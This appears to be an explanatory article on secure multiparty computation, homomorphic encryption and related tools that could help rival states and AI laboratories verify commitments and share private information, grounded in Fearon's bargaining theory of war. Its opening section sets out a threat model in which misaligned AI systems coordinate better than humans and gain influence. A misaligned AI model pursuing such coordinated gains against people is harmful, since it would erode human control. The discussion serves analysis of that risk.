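# AI and cryptographic tools for verifiable commitments and private information sharing among rivals

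## Why rivals miss agreements that would benefit them all

Rival states and companies often fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all. Two governments may each spend heavily on weapons that only offset the other's, and two AI developers may each skimp on safety tests because each expects the other to. To agree to stop, rivals usually need honest information about what each side has and some assurance that each will keep its word, both of which they have trouble supplying. A verifiable commitment is a promise that lets the other side check whether it has been kept. Private information sharing lets a rival learn one fact, such as whether a data centre is training a banned model, without learning anything else about the site. Cryptographers and hardware engineers have built tools that serve one or both purposes, and AI researchers have more recently proposed using AI systems as inspectors,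 negotiators and arbitrators.

Some of the interest in these tools comes from AI safety. An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what the people it works for want, and misaligned (or unaligned) if it pursues some other goal. Every group that acts together has a coordination cost, which is whatever it spends or loses in finding, agreeing on, checking and enforcing a joint course of action. This cost is substantial for people. If it were much lower for misaligned AI systems, they would benefit from a cohesion gap, which is the advantage that agents acting as one have over a divided group with equal or greater resources.

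### A majority that cannot act as one

This worry starts from an argument that humans should be fine, which Paul Christiano makes in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and each copying its strategy for gaining influence. By symmetry, every group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans as a whole should keep 99%. The argument assumes that whatever an unaligned AI might do to shape the distant future, a human group of about the same size can do something equivalent and gain roughly as much flexible influence. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. Flexible influence is influence that people can decide how to use later, which matters because they do not yet know what they want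 in the long run.

Christiano took the symmetry step from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, which contains a proof. In Taylor's game, each player chooses an action and then receives a share of the total. Shares are never negative and always add up to one, and the rules treat all players alike. An unknown fact about the world may also affect the payoffs. Suppose that ten of 1,000 players form a hostile coalition, and the majority of 990 splits into 99 teams of ten. Each team draws its actions from the same probability distribution as the coalition. The rules then don't distinguish among the 100 groups, so each can expect a hundredth of the total, whatever the unknown fact is.

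The 99 teams don't have to talk to each other. The ten members of each team have to coordinate, but only as closely as their ten opponents do. Taylor considers this a strength, since a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, and a plan that required the whole majority to share a secret would be implausible. She also acknowledges that copying a strategy requires knowing it and adapting it to one's own circumstances, and that it is unclear how to adapt it when the two sides have different positions and assets.

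The fixed total is also a strong assumption, because it rules out any move that destroys part of what the players are competing for. Christiano lists eleven ways strategy-stealing could fail. In one, a 1% minority threatens to destroy the world unless it receives half, and the majority cannot copy that threat.

The ninth item on his list concerns coordination, and he credits it to Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals. AI systems may have long-term values that are easier to state formally and reason about than human values are. Several such systems could then write down an explicit compromise between their values and pursue it, whereas humans would have to set up a body to govern whatever their joint venture produced. The AIs holding 1% could form one very efficient coalition while the humans failed to form 99 others to match it. The teams of ten in Taylor's proof could still be defined,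 but their members would not act together.

Christiano does not expect this to be a big problem. He argues that the damage can be no larger than the efficiency gain from being a large coalition, and that it shrinks when people who want flexible influence have better governance mechanisms. He thinks the available mechanisms are decent. People could hold lotteries that concentrate influence in one winner, perhaps after giving everyone time to grow wiser and to bargain over how the winnings will be used before they know who wins. They could split a coalition's output equitably and negotiate its use afterwards. They could also add votes that overrule certain uses of resources, delegate different kinds of authority to different systems, or rely on trusted parties. He adds that many of these procedures work much better among people who have fairly similar preferences or who trust one another to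 behave decently.

How much the cohesion gap matters also depends on whether it causes a one-time loss or a difference in growth rates. In an invented example, an AI coalition starts with 1% of all resources and humans hold the rest. If quarrels wasted half of what humans hold, the coalition's effective share would rise only to about 2%. If instead its resources grew by 10% a year and human resources by 5%, the two would be equal in about 99 years.

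Christiano's optimism seems reasonable for people who already trust each other but less so for rivals, because every remedy he names is itself an agreement. Lottery losers have to accept the draw, and coalition members have to report their output honestly before anyone can divide it equitably. Christiano acknowledges that bargaining failures could stop diverse groups from reaching efficient outcomes. Political scientists have studied such failures most closely in the case of war.

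### Why a deal should exist

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when fighting is costly. Whatever settlement a war produces, both sides would have done better to agree to it beforehand and avoid the cost of fighting. An explanation that assumes rational leaders therefore has to show what prevented the earlier agreement, and Fearon argued that most standard explanations never address this.

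Fearon's model has two states, A and B, dividing a prize. Let *x* be A's share, between 0 and 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p*, and the war costs A an amount *c*<sub>A</sub> and B an amount *c*<sub>B</sub>. War is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. A prefers peace whenever *x* is more than *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B prefers peace whenever *x* is less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both costs are positive, so there is always a gap between these limits. Fearon calls this gap the bargaining range, and its width is the sum of the two costs.

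Suppose A and B are rivals for a prize worth 100. A would win a war with probability 60%, and war would cost each side 10. Fighting is therefore worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than war would.

The result needs only the mild assumptions that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake and that the prize is divisible. When the prize can't be divided, as with a throne that only one prince can occupy, side payments or a lottery can usually solve the problem. Fearon mentions Mafia families that drew lots for construction contracts to avoid a war among themselves. He still considered indivisible prizes a possible, though weak, explanation for war. Powell (2006) rejected even that, arguing that a bargaining range exists in these cases too. Fearon's model leaves out leaders who start wars because the burden will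 fall on others, and leaders who are simply irrational. He thought both were important in practice, and better information or firmer promises would not obviously stop either kind of leader from starting a war.

### Private information

If A instead privately believes it has an 85% chance of winning, war is worth 75 to A, so it demands at least 75. B still puts A's chance at 60% and will concede no more than 70, so no deal is acceptable to both. In general, the bargaining range disappears once the two estimates of A's chances differ by more than the combined cost of war. Here they differ by 25, and the combined cost is 20.

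If A is right, perhaps because it has a weapon that B has not heard of, B's chance of winning is only 15%. War is then worth 5 to B, which would gladly settle for 25, so both sides would gain if B learned the truth. But A would claim to have a secret weapon even if it had none, because the claim, if B believed it, would move the settlement in A's favour. B knows this and discounts what A says. Fearon therefore attributes war to private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. Ignorance alone would not be enough to cause war, because the parties could simply share what they know.

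A could show B the weapon, but that may make it less useful. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan was willing to compromise and had made repeated offers. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply said its army was better than it looked, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

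Talks can also break down when both sides agree on their chances of winning. Suppose both know that A has a 60% chance, but A does not know how costly war would be for B. B's cost is 10 with probability one third and 30 with probability two thirds. A can demand 70, which B will accept in either case, or 90, which B will accept if its cost is 30 but fight over if its cost is 10. Demanding 90 gives A a two-thirds chance of getting 90 and a one-third chance of a war worth 50, an average of about 77. A rational A therefore demands 90, accepting a one-third chance of a war that neither side wants. If B's cost is 10, it would like to say so, but it would say the same if its cost were 30. Fearon proves for a model of this kind that such announcements do not change A's demand or the risk of war (setting aside cases in which A chooses its demand at random).

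A state can convey its resolve by sending a signal that a less determined state would not want to send, such as mobilising troops. But such signals tend to raise the risk of war. In July 1914 Russian diplomats warned Berlin that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, and the German foreign secretary told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". By the time the powers had sent more convincing signals, backing down had become much harder.

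Fearon cautions that hidden military strength may not often cause wars. If it did, the archives should show leaders inferring from an opponent's stubbornness that the opponent was stronger than they had thought, but he knew of no clear case. Leaders often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight, but disagreements about who would win may come more from bad reasoning about the same facts. In that case, a shared and trusted analysis would help more than a protected exchange of data.

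### The commitment problem

A deal can fail even when neither side has anything to hide, because a party would gain by breaking it later and cannot prove in advance that it will not. This is called a commitment problem.

Lotteries are the simplest example of the problem. Suppose A and B draw lots for the whole prize of 100, and A has a 60% chance of winning. Before the draw, both prefer this to war, since A expects 60 instead of 50 and B expects 40 instead of 30. But if A loses, it gets nothing and could still start a war worth 50 to it. Unless something binds A to the result, B has no reason to take part. The lotteries that Christiano recommends would also need a way to bind the loser to the result.

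Fearon gives most weight to shifts in power. Suppose the prize pays 100 every year and both sides value each year's income at nine tenths of the previous year's, which makes the whole stream worth 1,000. A war costs each side 100, again a tenth of the total. Both sides know that A has a 60% chance of winning a war today and will have an 80% chance from next year.

If B fights now, it expects 400 − 100 = 300. If it waits, war next year will be worth only 200 − 100 = 100 to B, so A will give it just enough to prevent war, which is 10 a year. The most A can offer B this year is the entire 100. B would then receive 100 now and future payments worth 90 today, for a total of 190. This is less than the 300 it expects from war, so B fights. Yet both would do better under a permanent division that gave B 35 a year, which would be worth 350 to B and 650 to A, compared with 300 and 500 from war. B rejects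 this division because A will want to revise it next year and nobody will be able to stop A.

Fearon's general condition for this outcome is δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)², where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are A's chances before and after the shift, δ is the weight on next year's income and *c*<sub>B</sub> is B's cost of war as a multiple of one year's prize. In the example the left side is 0.12 and the right side 0.01. B fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, whether or not it also fears an attack.

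An advantage for whoever attacks first has a similar effect. If A would win 75% of the time by striking first and 45% of the time if B struck first, A needs at least 65 to refrain from attacking and B will leave it no more than 55, so no division satisfies both. Powell traces these cases, along with disputes over territory that itself confers military power, to a single cause, large and rapid changes in the distribution of power, which advanced AI might well produce. Fearon finds one remedy in older diplomacy, where the rising side gave away some of the sources of its new strength by allowing its neighbours compensating gains in territory.

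### Inspection that exposes secrets

Rivals could address both problems by letting each other send inspectors, who could confirm a claim about strength or catch a broken promise early enough for the victim to respond. But the inspectors would also see things unrelated to the claim.

Suppose A and B agree to split the earlier prize of 100, with 55 for A and 45 for B, on condition that A admits inspectors to its bases. While checking for banned weapons, the inspectors learn where A's defences are weak, and A's chance of winning a war falls from 60% to 40%. War is now worth 60 − 10 = 50 to B, more than the 45 it gets from the agreement. A expects this and keeps the inspectors out, even if it has no banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control.

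In the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, as Mark Daley recounts in *Proving the Negative* (2026). Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections were useful, but each was also an opportunity for espionage. The two governments had other differences too, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive checks.

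Daley expects the same difficulty if the United States and China ever agree to declare large AI training runs to each other. To confirm that a run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask about chip inventories, the connections between chips, network traffic and the training workload itself. The answers could also reveal how fast the other country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and which sites do national security work. Better analysis may not help, because software that detects a forbidden run can also extract more unintended information from the same records, including those the monitor stored years earlier. Daley also points out that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. A country that expects a lead in AI to bring a lasting monopoly has little reason to join, even if the inspectors are discreet.

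### Which tool addresses which obstacle

Where a bargaining range does exist, several kinds of tool might help rivals reach an agreement. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), by the research group Forethought, describes AI systems that search for bargains using each party's confidential information, settle disputes cheaply, and monitor compliance without revealing what they observe. These are early sketches, and Forethought expects that the actual technologies could look quite different. Some cryptographic tools are much further developed. Each kind of tool mainly addresses one or two of the three obstacles.

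| Tool | What it does | Main obstacle it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption | Parties compute a joint result from data that stay secret | Private information |
| Trusted hardware with attestation | A chip signs a statement of which software it is running | Inspection that exposes secrets |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | One party proves that a statement is true and reveals nothing else | Inspection that exposes secrets |
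| Layered checks on AI training | Several independent kinds of evidence make cheating hard to hide | Commitment problem; inspection that exposes secrets |
| AI inspectors | An AI system examines secret material and reports only a verdict | Inspection that exposes secrets |
| AI negotiators and mediators | AI systems search for a deal using what each side will not tell the other | Private information |
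| Conditional commitments | Each side binds itself only if the other does | Commitment problem |
| Smart contracts | A program on a shared ledger holds assets and releases them by fixed rules | Commitment problem |

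## Computing a joint answer from secret data

In Fearon's bargaining problem, A and B would both gain if B learned A's true strength, but A can't show its evidence without making its weapons less useful. An honest outsider could help by taking each side's figures in private, doing the calculation, and announcing only the result. But rivals rarely have anyone they both trust to do this. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a protocol that lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. If it works, they learn only what the outsider would have told them.

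### Adding secret numbers

Suppose three AI laboratories want to know how many safety incidents they had in total last year, but none wants to disclose its own count. The counts are 4, 9 and 2. The laboratories agree to do all arithmetic modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of any result.

To split its count of 4, Laboratory A picks two random numbers between 0 and 99, say 37 and 81, and works out which third number in that range makes the total end in 04. The answer is 86, because 37 + 81 + 86 = 204. It keeps 37, sends 81 to B and sends 86 to C. The other two laboratories split their counts in the same way. Cryptographers call the pieces shares and the method additive secret sharing.

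| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Total modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 37 | 81 | 86 | 4 |
| B's count | 52 | 14 | 43 | 9 |
| C's count | 68 | 95 | 39 | 2 |
| Column sum | 57 | 90 | 68 | 15 |

Each laboratory adds up the column it holds and publishes the sum. The three sums add up to 215, so the total is 15. B has received only one of A's three shares, the 81. Every count from 0 to 99 fits that share equally well, so B learns nothing about A's count from it, however powerful B's computers are.

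### Multiplying them

Multiplication is harder because the product of two shared numbers *x* and *y* includes terms that combine one laboratory's share of *x* with another's share of *y*, and no laboratory can compute those terms alone. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver. Before the calculation starts, the laboratories obtain shares of three numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, where *a* and *b* are random, *c* = *ab*, and no laboratory knows any of the three.

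To multiply *x* by *y*, they pool their shares to reveal *d* = *x* − *a* and *e* = *y* − *b*. Since *a* and *b* are random and secret, *d* and *e* give away nothing about *x* and *y*. The product is then

*xy* = (*a* + *d*)(*b* + *e*) = *c* + *db* + *ea* + *de*.

Each laboratory knows *d* and *e* and has shares of *a*, *b* and *c*, so it can compute its own share of the right-hand side. One laboratory also adds the *de* term. If *x* is 4, *y* is 9 and the triple is 7, 5 and 35, then *d* is −3, *e* is 4, and the product is 35 − 15 + 28 − 12 = 36.

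The parties have to use a fresh triple each time. If they hid two secret numbers with the same *a*, anyone could subtract one published value from the other and learn the difference between the secrets. For this reason, *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), a system for running language models under MPC, uses a new random mask for every value.

Programmers can build any calculation out of additions and multiplications, so in principle these two operations are enough for an auction or a neural network. The parties can add shares without communicating, but every multiplication requires an exchange of messages. Comparing two secret numbers to find the larger takes even more communication, because the parties have to work through the numbers bit by bit. In *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?*, Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues designed a comparison of 32-bit numbers that takes fewer than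 20 rounds of messages, or fewer than 10 with a further trick, while an earlier method needed more than 100.

### Finding what two lists have in common

Some common questions have faster, specialized protocols. One of these, private set intersection, lets two parties find which items appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. Two AI companies might use it to check whether any customer has been trying to build weapons with both companies' models.

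Two companies can find the names that appear on both their lists by turning each name into a number *h* and blinding it twice. For names on the first company's list, the first company raises *h* to a secret power *a*, modulo a large prime, and the second raises the result to its own secret power *b*. For the second company's list, they do the same in the opposite order. A name on both lists produces the same number either way, because (*h*<sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>*b*</sup> = (*h*<sup>*b*</sup>)<sup>*a*</sup>. Neither company can test guesses on its own, since it lacks the other's secret power. This makes the method safer than comparing names scrambled with a public formula, which would let either company scramble every name it could think of and look for matches.

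### Parties that snoop, cheat or quit

So far every laboratory has followed the instructions. Cryptographers call parties semi-honest if they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive, and malicious if they may do anything. The incident count above is safe against semi-honest parties, but a malicious C could publish 78 instead of 68, and the others would accept a total of 25. To prevent this, the parties can attach to every shared value an authentication code computed with a key that no single party holds. An altered share then almost certainly fails the check.

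Security also depends on how many parties cheat. Beaver's *Multiparty Protocols Tolerating Half Faulty Processors* shows that a group whose members can all broadcast to one another can compute any function of their private inputs, revealing only the result, as long as fewer than half of them are malicious. The previous limit was a third. This result doesn't cover two rivals dealing directly with each other, because one cheater is already half of the group.

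Such pairs face a limit that Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* for two parties who want to flip a fair coin by exchanging messages. At every point, each party has a fallback, the result it will settle for if the other stops responding. The two fallbacks are independent before the first message and should agree by the end, so one party's fallback must become informative before the other's does. A party can watch its own fallback and quit when it dislikes the result, leaving the other with an older one. Cleve proved that if a protocol always gives honest parties the same result after *r* rounds, one party can cheat and bias the other's coin by at least 1/(8*r* + 2).

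With 100 rounds this guaranteed bias is only about an eighth of a percentage point, and Cleve also described a protocol in which the bias shrinks as the number of rounds grows. Quitting can do more damage in other calculations. If the three laboratories publish their column sums in turn, C can wait for 57 and 90, add its own 68, learn that the total is 15, and then publish nothing. *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) states that, as a consequence of Cleve's result, no protocol without an honest majority can guarantee for every function that if one party gets the answer, the other gets it too.

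Three parties can avoid this by using Adi Shamir's method, in which the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each party receives one other point on the line. Any two points determine the line, so two laboratories can finish the calculation if the third leaves. But the same two could secretly pool their points and read the third's data. Additive sharing requires all three to take part, which protects each input better but lets any one of them block the result. Rival states would have to decide which risk they fear more, and if two of the three are allies, the third will probably prefer additive sharing.

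Cleve's result also leaves some useful exceptions. Gordon and colleagues found completely fair two-party protocols for a class of functions that includes the "millionaires' problem", in which two people find out who is richer without revealing their wealth. The inputs must come from a fairly small range. Two states that want to know which has more missiles face the same calculation, so neither could gain by quitting the protocol early. Gordon and Katz (2008) showed in *Partial Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* that a weaker guarantee is possible for a much broader class of functions.

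The impossibility result also assumes a party that will do anything to gain an advantage. Groce and Katz, in *Fair Computation with Rational Players*, instead assumed that the parties are rational. They pointed out that an earlier negative result about rational parties relied on a case in which neither side had a reason to run the calculation, even if fairness was guaranteed. Rivals who both want the answer are in a better position. Each side can also see if the other quits, so a state that expects to need the other's cooperation again has some reason to stay until the end.

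### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data while it stays encrypted. The parties encrypt their inputs and send them to one computer, which does the whole computation without being able to read anything. The parties don't have to exchange messages while it runs.

Most current schemes rely on a mathematical problem called learning with errors. In a toy version, the secret key is 123 and all arithmetic is modulo 1,000. Encrypting the number 4 starts with choosing a random number, say 57, and multiplying it by the key, which gives 7,011, or 11 modulo 1,000. Adding the message times 100, which is 400, and a small random error, say 3, gives 414. The encrypted message is the pair (57, 414). Someone who knows the key can recompute the 11 from the 57, subtract it from 414 to get 403, and round to the nearest hundred to recover the 4.

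Encrypting the number 2 in the same way, with 81 as the random number and 4 as the error, gives (81, 167). Anyone can add the two pairs without knowing the key, which gives (138, 581). To decrypt the sum, the key holder multiplies 138 by the key, 123, to get 974 modulo 1,000, and subtracts this from 581. This gives −393, or 607 modulo 1,000, which rounds to 600 and so represents 6. The computer that added the pairs has computed 4 + 2 without learning either number or their sum.

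A real key is a long list of numbers. Without the errors, an attacker who knew enough of the messages could find the key by solving ordinary simultaneous equations. The errors make that method fail, and nobody has published an efficient replacement. The encryption's security depends on the assumption that none exists, which cryptographers have studied closely but not proven. Additive secret sharing doesn't depend on any such assumption.

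The errors are also the main practical difficulty. In the example they added up to 7, but a total above 50 would make the result round to the wrong number. Multiplication makes the errors grow much faster than addition does, so early schemes could only handle short calculations. Craig Gentry overcame this limit in 2009 with the first fully homomorphic scheme (*Towards Deep Encrypted Training*, 2026).

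Gentry's method is called bootstrapping. Decryption removes the errors, but the computer doing the work must not have the key. However, decryption is itself a calculation, so the computer can run it under encryption. The key's owner supplies an encrypted copy of the key, which the computer uses to run the decryption procedure on the error-laden ciphertext (the encrypted number). The result is a new encryption of the same number. It contains only the errors that bootstrapping introduced, so the calculation can continue for as long as necessary.

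AI applications mostly use a scheme called CKKS, after the initials of its four inventors. It packs many numbers into each ciphertext and treats the errors like the rounding errors of ordinary computer arithmetic, so the results are approximate. CKKS can only add numbers, multiply them and move them around within a ciphertext, so programmers have to replace every other function in a neural network with a polynomial that stays close to it over a chosen interval. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, set these intervals by looking at typical text. They caution that some inputs may still fall outside them, so they add safety margins and checks.

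In the system that Fan and colleagues built, one client owns both the data and the key. Rivals could not use this arrangement, because whoever held the key could decrypt everyone's inputs. Threshold encryption solves this by splitting the key. In the toy example, the key 123 could be split among three states as 40, 50 and 33. To decrypt the pair (138, 581), each state multiplies 138 by its own piece and publishes the result, with a little extra error to hide the piece. Subtracting all three results from 581 reveals the answer. No state can decrypt anything alone, and each can repeat the calculation on the encrypted inputs before helping to decrypt, to make sure it is decrypting only the agreed result. The last state to contribute can still read the answer and withhold its own part, so Cleve's limit still applies.

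### Farmers, satellites and salaries

Danish sugar-beet farmers took part in what Bogetoft and colleagues call the first large-scale practical use of MPC. The farmers held contracts to supply Danisco, the country's only beet processor. When the European Union cut its support for beet production, the contracts needed to move to the farms that could use them most profitably. An auction would have done this, but the bids would have revealed how productive and well off the farmers were, which Danisco could have used in later price negotiations. Danisco could not accept an auction run without its involvement, partly because some of the contracts secured debts that farmers owed it. Hiring a consultancy as a trusted auctioneer would have been expensive.

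Instead, Danisco, the growers' association and the research team each ran one of three servers, and the bidders' computers split every bid among them using Shamir's method. Each of the 1,229 bidders stated how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices, which came to about nine million numbers. The servers compared total supply with total demand at the middle price, then at the middle of the remaining half, and so on, until they found the price at which the two matched. This took about 12 secure comparisons. On 14 January 2008, bidders traded production rights for about 25,000 tons of beets. Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008) reports around 2,400 bids, none of which was decrypted before the price was known.

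The team did not time the auction itself, but in tests with random bids on the same three laptops, the calculation took less than an hour and a half even with 3,000 bidders. Most of that time went into unpacking the bids. In a survey of the farmers, 78% agreed it was important to keep their bids confidential.

The auction assumed semi-honest servers. Bogetoft and colleagues explain that none of the three organisations seriously suspected the others of an active attack, and that none wanted to be responsible for storing the bids. Any two organisations could have combined their shares and read all the bids. Their interests conflicted, but they trusted each other far more than hostile states do.

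In a case closer to international security, satellite operators want to avoid collisions, but many treat their exact orbits as secret. A 2014 RAND Corporation report suggested that they use MPC, and *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (Hemenway, Lu and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to do it. Two operators enter their satellites' orbits and learn only the chance of a collision. Calculating that chance requires estimating a difficult triple integral very precisely with protocols designed for whole numbers. Hemenway and colleagues report that the calculation takes a few minutes on an ordinary laptop, and they show how to add authentication codes to protect against operators who deviate from the protocol.

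This was a prototype, and researchers are still refining the idea. *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat* (Varkel, 2026) extends ShareSat, an MPC system for the same purpose, with a method for estimating a satellite's position between recorded points. In tests on European Space Agency data, only one configuration met the precision limits for both position and velocity.

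The Boston Women's Workforce Council uses MPC to measure the gap between men's and women's wages. Local employers were willing to help but not to hand over their payrolls. The software splits each employer's figures into pieces and masks them with random numbers, so the council sees only totals. *Secure multi-party computation for analytics deployed as a lightweight web application* reports that the builders designed the software for people with minimal expertise and no special equipment, and that it supported data collections in 2015 and 2016. The council's *Gender and Racial wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers* lists 69 participating companies in 2016 and 134 in 2021, when the data covered 156,000 employees and $17.4 billion in annual wages. Boston University's *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023) reports a 30% decline in the gender wage gap.

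### The cost of running an AI model in secret

The auction and the wage study need little more than sums and comparisons. Rivals might also want to run an AI model on secret data, for example to read one side's documents and answer an agreed question. Running a model requires billions of multiplications, and functions that both MPC and homomorphic encryption handle badly.

MPC slows a model down even before the parties send anything over a network. In laptop tests where a single party did all the work, *Federated Inference* (2026) found that small models ran 50 to 200 times slower under MPC than normally. Communication adds further delay. In one experiment in *Private Vertical Federated Inference for Time-Series* (2026), lengthening the round trip between the parties from 1 to 40 milliseconds raised MPC's share of the running time from about 60% to about 95%.

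Rivals are unlikely to keep their servers in the same building, so this delay is hard to avoid. Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026), in *Beyond Latency*, treat long-distance connections as the normal case because servers in one place under one operator can hardly count as independent. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, speed up the arithmetic but not the messages. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes communication as setting a minimum delay that no GPU can reduce.

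The parties can do much of the work before they have any data. In Ma and colleagues' system, two servers each receive large keys in advance. The system runs GPT-style models and BERT, a family of language models from 2018, 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as the best earlier system of this kind, and the servers exchange 9% to 16% less data during the run. But the servers can use each key only once, and Huang and colleagues found that generating and delivering such keys, which take up several gigabytes, accounts for most of the approach's overhead. The security proof for Ma and colleagues' system also assumes that both servers follow the protocol and do not collude, which is a strong assumption if each rival runs one of them.

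Homomorphic encryption needs hardly any communication but far more computation. Fan and colleagues released an open-source system that runs Llama-3-8B, a small open model Meta published in 2024, on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (roughly 100 words). *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that automatically divides this kind of work among several GPUs. The H100 in the table is an Nvidia data-centre GPU.

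| Source | Model | Hardware | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 366.4 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| You and colleagues | BERT-Base | One H100 | 15.0 seconds |
| You and colleagues | BERT-Base | Eight H100s | 4.9 seconds |

Without encryption, the same pass through Llama-3-8B takes about two trillion arithmetic operations, which an H100 can do in roughly a hundredth of a second. By this rough estimate, encryption makes the pass nearly 10,000 times slower on a single chip. The Llama times also cover only reading the prompt. Writing an answer would take another pass for every token.

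Progress has still been fast. On a single older GPU, You and colleagues ran BERT-Base in 24.6 seconds, compared with 602 seconds reported for an earlier system from 2025. Bootstrapping is also getting faster. *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (2026) reports refreshing a full ciphertext of single-bit values in 5.24 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. Eight GPUs ran the encrypted Llama only about 3.7 to 4 times as fast as one, because some steps have to wait for others.

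Engineers have also designed chips specifically for homomorphic encryption. Huang and colleagues expect such chips to bring large improvements, but they knew of none on the market in the spring of 2026. *Cerium* (2025), another system for running encrypted models on several GPUs, aims to narrow the performance gap between ordinary GPUs and these specialised chips. Huang and colleagues also expect hardware trends to favour homomorphic encryption over MPC, since computing power usually improves faster than communication.

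For now, rivals could use these methods to run a small classifier on a short document. They could not run a leading AI model on thousands of pages, because such a model is far larger than Llama-3-8B and the work required also grows with the length of the text. Most of the measurements above also apply only when the parties follow the protocol, and protecting against cheating would slow the computation further. Trusted hardware is much faster, but the parties have to trust the chip.

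### What the answer gives away

MPC and homomorphic encryption hide everything except the result, but the result may be enough to work out the inputs. Suppose laboratories A and B add up their incident counts and get 13. A can subtract its own 4 and learn that B had 9, and no protocol can prevent this. If laboratory C joins, A learns only that B and C had 11 incidents between them, but if A and B share their counts with each other, they can work out C's.

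Repeating a calculation can also reveal more than any single answer. Suppose two states use a fair protocol for the millionaires' problem to compare their missile stocks, and B has between 0 and 127 missiles. If A can repeat the comparison with a different number each time, it needs only seven tries to find B's exact total, because each answer halves the remaining range. The parties therefore have to agree on both the question and how often they may ask it. Prompted by the Boston wage study, *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* examines this kind of leak for average salaries and points out that the standard definitions of MPC security do not cover it.

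The usual remedy is differential privacy, which adds random noise to the result. A calculation is differentially private if changing one party's input changes the probability of any particular result by at most a factor of *e*<sup>ε</sup>. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. The parties have to generate the noise jointly, inside the protocol, because anyone who knew it could subtract it from the result.

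Suppose each laboratory has at most 20 incidents and ε is 1, so the factor is about 2.7. The standard method then adds noise that averages 20 in either direction to a true total of only 15 across the three laboratories, which makes the published number nearly worthless. Setting ε to 10 cuts the average noise to 2 but raises the factor to about 22,000, which gives almost no protection. If 1,000 laboratories took part, with an average of five incidents each, the total would be 5,000 and noise of 20 would hardly matter. Differential privacy therefore suits large surveys much better than talks between two or three powers.

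A small group can reveal less about its members' data by asking a narrower question. The laboratories, for example, could compute only whether their total is above 10. Even a narrow answer may sometimes reveal too much. In the earlier example, where A did not know whether B would lose 10 or 30 in a war, B would be worse off if A learned that the figure was 30, because A could then safely demand 90. B has no reason to join a calculation that would reveal this, however well the protocol protects the rest of its data.

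### Inputs that are false

An MPC protocol computes correctly on whatever the parties enter, including lies. If laboratory B enters 0 instead of 9, the total comes out as 6, and A and C cannot tell that it is wrong, but B can add the 9 it left out and learn the true total of 15.

Protocols can check the form of an input, but such a check can't establish whether a plausible number is true. Bogetoft and colleagues describe a version of their auction that rejects numbers that are too large and bids in which a buyer asks for more beets as the price rises. They left this protection out of the real auction because they considered the risk too small to justify it.

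Participants in the Danish, Boston and satellite projects had little reason to lie. A farmer who misstated what he wanted risked buying or selling at a bad price. Boston employers had volunteered for a study that would publish only combined figures. Two satellite operators who enter false orbits may lose both satellites, although an operator with a spy satellite might take that risk.

For Fearon's rivals, MPC would remove one obstacle to an honest exchange, because A could describe its secret weapon without making the weapon less useful. But A would still have an incentive to exaggerate, so B would trust the protocol's output no more than it trusted A's words.

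Rivals can make lying harder if someone with different interests holds a record of the same facts. Suppose a laboratory declares which AI chips it owns, and the manufacturer has a list of the chips it sold to the laboratory. A private comparison of the two lists would reveal undeclared chips without showing a rival the rest of either list, although it would miss any bought through a middleman. Negotiators can also try to design rules under which honesty is in each side's interest. Alternatively, a tamper-resistant sensor or chip can sign each measurement when it takes it, and the protocol can accept only signed data, but the rivals then need to trust the signing device.

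## Trusted hardware that proves what software it runs

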